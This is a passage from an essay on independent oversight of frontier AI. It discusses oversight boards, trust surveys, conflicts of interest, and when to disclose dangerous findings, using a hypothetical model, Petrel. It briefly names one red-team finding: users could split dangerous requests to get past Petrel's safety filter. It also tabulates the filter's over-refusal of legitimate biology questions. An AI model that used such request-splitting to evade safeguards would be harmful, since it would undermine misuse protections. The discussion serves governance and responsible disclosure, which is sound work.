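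The duty to respond has had some effect. Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) says the company had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025. The board counts 75% of its recommendations as implemented in full or in part. That figure is hard to interpret, since "in part" could mean nearly everything or very little, and a board can raise its success rate by asking for easier things. The Oversight Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* also criticizes Meta for leaving a few recommendations under "feasibility assessment" for more than two years. An AI board could prevent this by setting a deadline for the developer to either give a date for the change or refuse with reasons.

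Yoshino and Lemos apply the same standards to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They report that Trust-appointed directors now hold a majority on the company's board, which is a real transfer of power. But the Trust's governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders can still override it through powers that few people understand. They also cite Nossel's criticism that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise users' rights.

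On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board published an open letter to AI companies, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance (2026), the letter called for overseers with diverse members who are independent of the companies they oversee. Meta funds the board, so its members have an obvious interest in presenting their own arrangement as independent. Still, a company-funded board with a guaranteed income, members whose positions are secure, and published rulings has a better claim to independence than any internal committee at a frontier developer.

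### When the experts work for the companies

Developers' best argument for a seat on a review board is their expertise. Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, agree that private firms have most of the technical expertise and that their engineers make many detailed decisions about how AI works. But they add that workers, users and other affected people also have information that a regulator needs. Halyard's engineers know how Petrel's filter works, but a hospital laboratory knows which legitimate questions the filter refuses.

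They warn that private governance can produce ceremonial structures that lend a company's acts "apparent legitimacy" without serving the public. They also expect a regulator that specialises in AI to be unusually easy to capture, because it would deal with a few rich companies with similar interests. They would rather strengthen existing agencies, which have legal authority and know their own fields. That works well for an AI tool that reads X-rays, which a medical regulator can compare with other medical devices, but less well for Petrel, whose risks are not confined to one industry. Mulligan worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, and the article's favourable examples come from that administration.

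Their most practical suggestion is to make the value judgements inside technical choices visible. When the US Census Bureau adopted a new method of protecting privacy, it published demonstration data from different versions of the system. People who used census data could then see how each version would affect them. Halyard could do the same for three possible settings of Petrel's filter:

| Setting | Dangerous requests blocked | Legitimate biology questions refused |
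|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 1% |
| Medium | 99% | 4% |
| Strict | 99.9% | 15% |

The filter's loose setting would refuse 100 of every 10,000 legitimate questions, and its strict setting would refuse 1,500. Engineers can measure these rates, but their training does not equip them to decide how many vaccine researchers' questions are worth refusing to prevent one dangerous answer. If the board announces only that the filter is "adequate", nobody outside the board can see that it made this choice or object to it.

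Mulligan and Bamberger think both regulators and the public need expertise for participation to be meaningful. A patient group with one volunteer cannot argue on equal terms with Halyard's research department. The board could pay a technical adviser to work for such groups, with access to the same evidence as the developer's representative.

Developers' acceptance of oversight can also change quickly. Mulligan and Bamberger recall that OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that the company would be enthusiastic about a new AI agency. He had proposed that the agency license the most capable systems. By 2025, he was asking for a "light touch" federal framework instead. A board that gave up some independence to win developers' support might not keep that support for long.

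### Whom do people trust?

Surveys give only limited support to the idea that people want industry kept out of oversight. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a June 2018 survey of 2,000 US adults about their confidence in various organisations to manage the development and use of AI "in the best interests of the public". Of the respondents, 41% had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in technology companies, compared with 26% for the federal government. Respondents trusted specific large companies less than technology companies in general.

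That survey predates ChatGPT, and opinions have probably changed since. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that, in an August 2024 survey of 5,410 US adults, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. The two questions cover different jobs, so the three-point gap is weak evidence of which group people would prefer as an overseer. But the low confidence in both suggests that a board can't rely on either for much credibility.

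In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast. People who share this concern may still disagree about who should slow it down.

None of these surveys compares a board that includes developers with one that doesn't. A better test would describe the same Petrel case to everyone and randomly vary whether company engineers, officials, professors or a mixture had made the decision. Half the participants should read about an approval and half about a refusal, because a developer's vote may affect trust differently in each case. Participants should include developers as well as members of the public.

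Open letters show what more committed people want. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared four that appeared between July and October 2026, all of which treated independent oversight as essential. One was signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, and another came from 84 academics, civil society organisations and technical experts, mostly from outside Europe and North America. Few people signed more than one letter, and the groups organised them separately. Pielemeier, whose organisation helped lead the project behind the letter from the 84, sees this as a lack of coordination. With so little overlap, a board that consulted only one of these groups could also wrongly believe it had heard from everyone who cared.

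### Reasons, dissent, interests and seats

Publishing reasons is the easiest way to make a board more legitimate, and it helps even when developers have a vote. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that the prospect of public challenge keeps powerful organisations responsive and can protect people whose interests a decision-maker forgot. People can't challenge reasons they haven't seen, so only a small circle can challenge the unpublished American framework. A board should publish the risk limit it used as well as its conclusion, since some critics will accept its estimate of the risk but think the limit is too high.

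Recorded dissent would add information that a single verdict leaves out. On Petrel's board, only the fifth reviewer knew that users could split up dangerous requests. A record of that reviewer's objection would let other experts check it and would show later whether the majority had been right to overrule it. It would also make the influence of the engineer from Wick easier to judge, because readers could see whether the engineer's vote decided the outcome.

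Dissent can be risky for people who work for the developer. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI fired in 2026, say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company's handling of their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, but the fear would be a problem even if OpenAI had good grounds for firing them. An internal board could record objections without names, though on a five-person committee colleagues might still guess who objected. Members of an outside board with secure terms can dissent by name more safely.

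Board members and evaluators should disclose more than payments from developers. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum have overlapping staff and boards and share funding from effective altruism, a movement whose donors support much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. One METR board member had been a founding adviser at another evaluator, Transluce. Such ties do not make anyone's findings wrong, and few people outside that network have the necessary skills. But if five evaluators with the same funder all say Petrel is safe, their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent judgments would be. A list of each person's interests could miss these connections, so a board should also publish the funders and former employers that its members and evaluators have in common.

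Disclosure may reveal a board's bias without correcting it, which is a reason to give seats to affected people as well. For a model like Petrel, it is hard to say who the affected people are, since a pandemic could affect everyone. The Oversight Board has a similar problem. *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, by Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, reports that 95% of the users the board serves live outside the United States. A few lay members cannot represent billions of people, but they can raise questions that specialists no longer ask.

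Laypeople have a strong claim to help decide whether a 5% chance of serious misuse is acceptable, because they would bear the risk, but they have much less to contribute to estimating whether the chance is 2% or 7%. NIH separated these roles to some extent in the 1970s, when its director revived a second committee to advise on recombinant DNA policy alongside the technical one. An AI board could let a mixed group set the limit before a review starts, then have independent experts estimate the risk. Developers would give evidence to both groups without a vote in either.

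### What if the details are dangerous?

Publishing the fifth reviewer's objection in full would help an attacker, but most of what people need in order to judge the board is harmless:

| Part of the finding | When to publish it |
|---|---|
| Members' interests, the vote and the risk limit | Immediately |
| The estimates of the risk and a general account of any disagreement | Immediately, without naming the weakness |
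| The type of weakness, such as split requests | After Halyard and other affected developers have had time to fix it |
| The prompts that worked | Never, although other reviewers may need to see them |

Someone other than Halyard should decide what to withhold and tell the public whether the missing parts affect the conclusions, as with embedded evaluators' reports. The public would still have to trust whoever does this, but only about the withheld material.

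If Halyard never fixed the weakness, the board might never publish it, so the mandate should set a deadline. Many security researchers give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before they reveal it. If a flaw could help someone make a virus, the board should keep the method secret even after the deadline, but it could announce that Petrel has a serious weakness that Halyard has not repaired.
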